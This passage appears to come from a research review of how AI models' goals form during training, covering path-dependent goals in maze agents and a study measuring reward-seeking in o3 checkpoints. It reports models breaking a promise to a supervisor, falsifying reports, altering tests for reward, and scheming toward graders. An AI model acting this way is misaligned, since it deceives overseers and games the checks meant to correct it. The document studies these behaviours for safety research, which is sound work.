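The agents' goals also depended on their training history. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even if the second goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the agents learned less about the new feature paired with it. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the result significantly.

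Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences. It replaces the network with a few hidden values, simulates how training would change them, and uses the results to predict the agent's choices. In a simplified version, each colour and each shape has a value, an object's score s is the sum of its two values, and an agent reaches the object with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training raises

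J = p + τh(p),

where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when p is one half, and τ controls how close to certainty training gets. J is highest when s = 1/τ. With τ = 0.25, training therefore stops when the goal object has a score of 4. The table shows the result if all values start at zero and change equally fast.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
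| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, red already provides half of the required score, so red and the new shape split the remaining 2. Red gains value, the old shape keeps its value, and the new shape ends with half the value it would have had if the agent had trained on the second stage alone. An agent with the values in the third row would prefer a red cross, with a score of 5, to the red diamond it was most recently rewarded for. Gradient descent on a linear model behaves the same way, moving to the nearest solution that fits the new data.

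The full method predicted the real agents' preferences well, including for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to. This shows that goals can be path-dependent and still be predictable from the training history.

It is less clear which features will matter in a new system. The maze agents relied more on shape than on colour, but Hubinger's talk described image networks that could have sorted objects by either feature and consistently used colour. A commenter blamed the training data for a related preference for texture, since developers often crop images so tightly that shapes disappear. With more natural crops, networks learned to use shape. Hubinger replied that data and inductive bias always act together. So even with simple images, one can't say which feature a network will prefer without specifying both.

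Larger systems also go through several stages of training, so the results give some reason to expect that goals from early stages will influence later ones. But the agents' goals were visible objects that a few values could describe. The experiment doesn't show how a language model would generalise from concepts such as honesty or reward, or how likely it would be to scheme.

### Measuring reward-seeking

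Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested large language models directly for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's output. An aligned model and a reward-seeker behave alike when the grader rewards what developers want, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards to conflict with what developers want.

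They fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. For the other, they said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If R is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure is

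Δ = logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(leadership prefers double),

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The graders' and users' preferences must conflict, because a model that had learned only the graders' preference might assume that users shared it and follow it to help them. The researchers taught the preferences through fine-tuning because a model that read them in its instructions might recognise a test. In one example, a model chose the users' preference because it thought that graders would reward that choice.

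As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the target each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. It had learned its target less thoroughly than the other two, and the original model already favoured the grader.

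They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader rose during the run. Preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on longer exercises.

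The largest effect appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
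|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was usually honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty in that condition is weak evidence that it would stay honest elsewhere. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking in a frontier model. But they come from a single run, and the versions tested were not the finished product. The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer, which would side with the grader to protect some other goal if it believed it was in training.

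The study also doesn't show whether training selected for reward-seeking. If some graders rewarded answers that the developers would have rejected, a model that aimed to satisfy the grader got more reward than an aligned one, so training selected for reward-seeking directly. If the graders' scores always matched the developers' judgment, the increase in reward-seeking must have come from an inductive bias. The first explanation is plausible because graders often contain mistakes. Repeating the run with those mistakes corrected would show how much they contributed to the increase.

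Results from two other models support a role for faulty rewards. Redwood Research had trained them on programming tasks in which they could earn reward by altering the tests. On one style preference, the average shift towards the grader's choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Such reward hacking need not involve reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles to collect points, without any concept of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may decline to cheat because it expects the grader to notice. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the change suggests that the two models had learned something broader than how to alter tests.

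vigji did not find this effect in Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning does not always increase reward-seeking. The amount of training, the tasks and the quality of the graders could all matter. But a negative result with this method is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model may reflect a poor set-up. Training a version of Olmo to please its grader, then checking whether the method detected this, would help to rule that out.

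Reinforcement learning does seem to affect how Olmo 3 describes its situation. The 2026 essay *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found that the model mentioned it might be in a test about 1% of the time during pretraining. The rate rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply when the model trained on preferences between answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. This is compatible with vigji's result, because a model can recognise a test without trying to please the grader. The findings suggest that a model can acquire some of the knowledge that reward-seeking and scheming require without acquiring either motive, and that one stage of training can reverse a trend that a later stage restores.
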